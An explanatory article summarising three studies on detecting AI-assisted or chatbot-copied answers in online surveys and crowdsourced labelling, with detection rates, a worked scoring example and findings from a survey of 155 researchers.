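Keystroke records can show that someone submitted 200 words after pressing twelve keys. An AI agent that fills in the whole survey is harder to catch. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate individual respondents to three real surveys. Given one real respondent and one imitation, the best existing text detectors ranked the imitation as more suspicious 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as unusually even lengths, reached 75%.

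The method is still too weak to justify excluding respondents automatically. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, it caught 28% of the agents. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 50 people.

### Rewarding what a chatbot could not supply

Votes and labels contain no prose to analyse, so *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for information in people's choices that a chatbot's choices lack. The evaluator asks a chatbot to judge the same items, then compares raters only within groups of items that got the same answer from the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot would send all four of these letters.

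| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's chatbot | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| Adviser Ana | Send | Send | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| Adviser Ben | Send | Send | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| Carl, who copies a chatbot | Send | Send | Send | Send |

A rater earns a bonus for matching a colleague's answer on the same letter and a penalty for matching the colleague's answer on a different letter. Ana matches Ben every time on the same letter and a third of the time on different letters, so she scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Carl, who copied a chatbot, matches Ben half the time in both cases, so he scores zero. If Ben had copied a chatbot too, he and Carl would have agreed on every letter, and simple agreement would have given both of them full marks. With the penalty, both would have scored zero, because their answers would have matched just as often on different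 letters.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of the raters in a set of 10,461 pairwise comparisons with simulated cheats, some copying GPT-4 and others answering carelessly. The method ranked a human rater above a cheat about 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% at best for the other methods. It did better because the evaluator's answers also came from GPT-4. When the evaluator and the cheats use different models, the copied answers can still share information that the method doesn't remove.

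The score can also be unfair to individuals. An honest adviser who happens to agree with the chatbot on everything looks exactly like Carl, and some human raters in the test scored lower than the average cheater. Low scores are safer for deciding whose work to check, or for estimating how much human information a dataset contains, than for refusing payment.

### What researchers do now

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, from August 2025 to March 2026. A hundred had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 of them to evaluate models' output. Forty-four of the hundred had noticed AI use in their data. The true share of affected studies could be higher, since researchers can miss AI use, or lower, since those who had seen the problem may have been more willing to respond.

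Of those 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had taken precautions. Of the 31, 68% had warned participants, a third had blocked copy and paste, and 61% had added attention checks, even though current AI programs pass such checks easily. Five of the ten who had expected AI use but taken no precautions said they didn't know what to do.

The 44 researchers most often recognised AI use by its writing style or by unusually fast answers (64% each). Speed may be a poor clue, because suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six. That difference could be chance. Of the researchers, 57% excluded suspect answers, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend publishing the exclusion rules and comparing the results with and without the suspect answers. If the winner changes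 between the two versions, the evaluator should not announce one.

Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which hadn't asked them not to.
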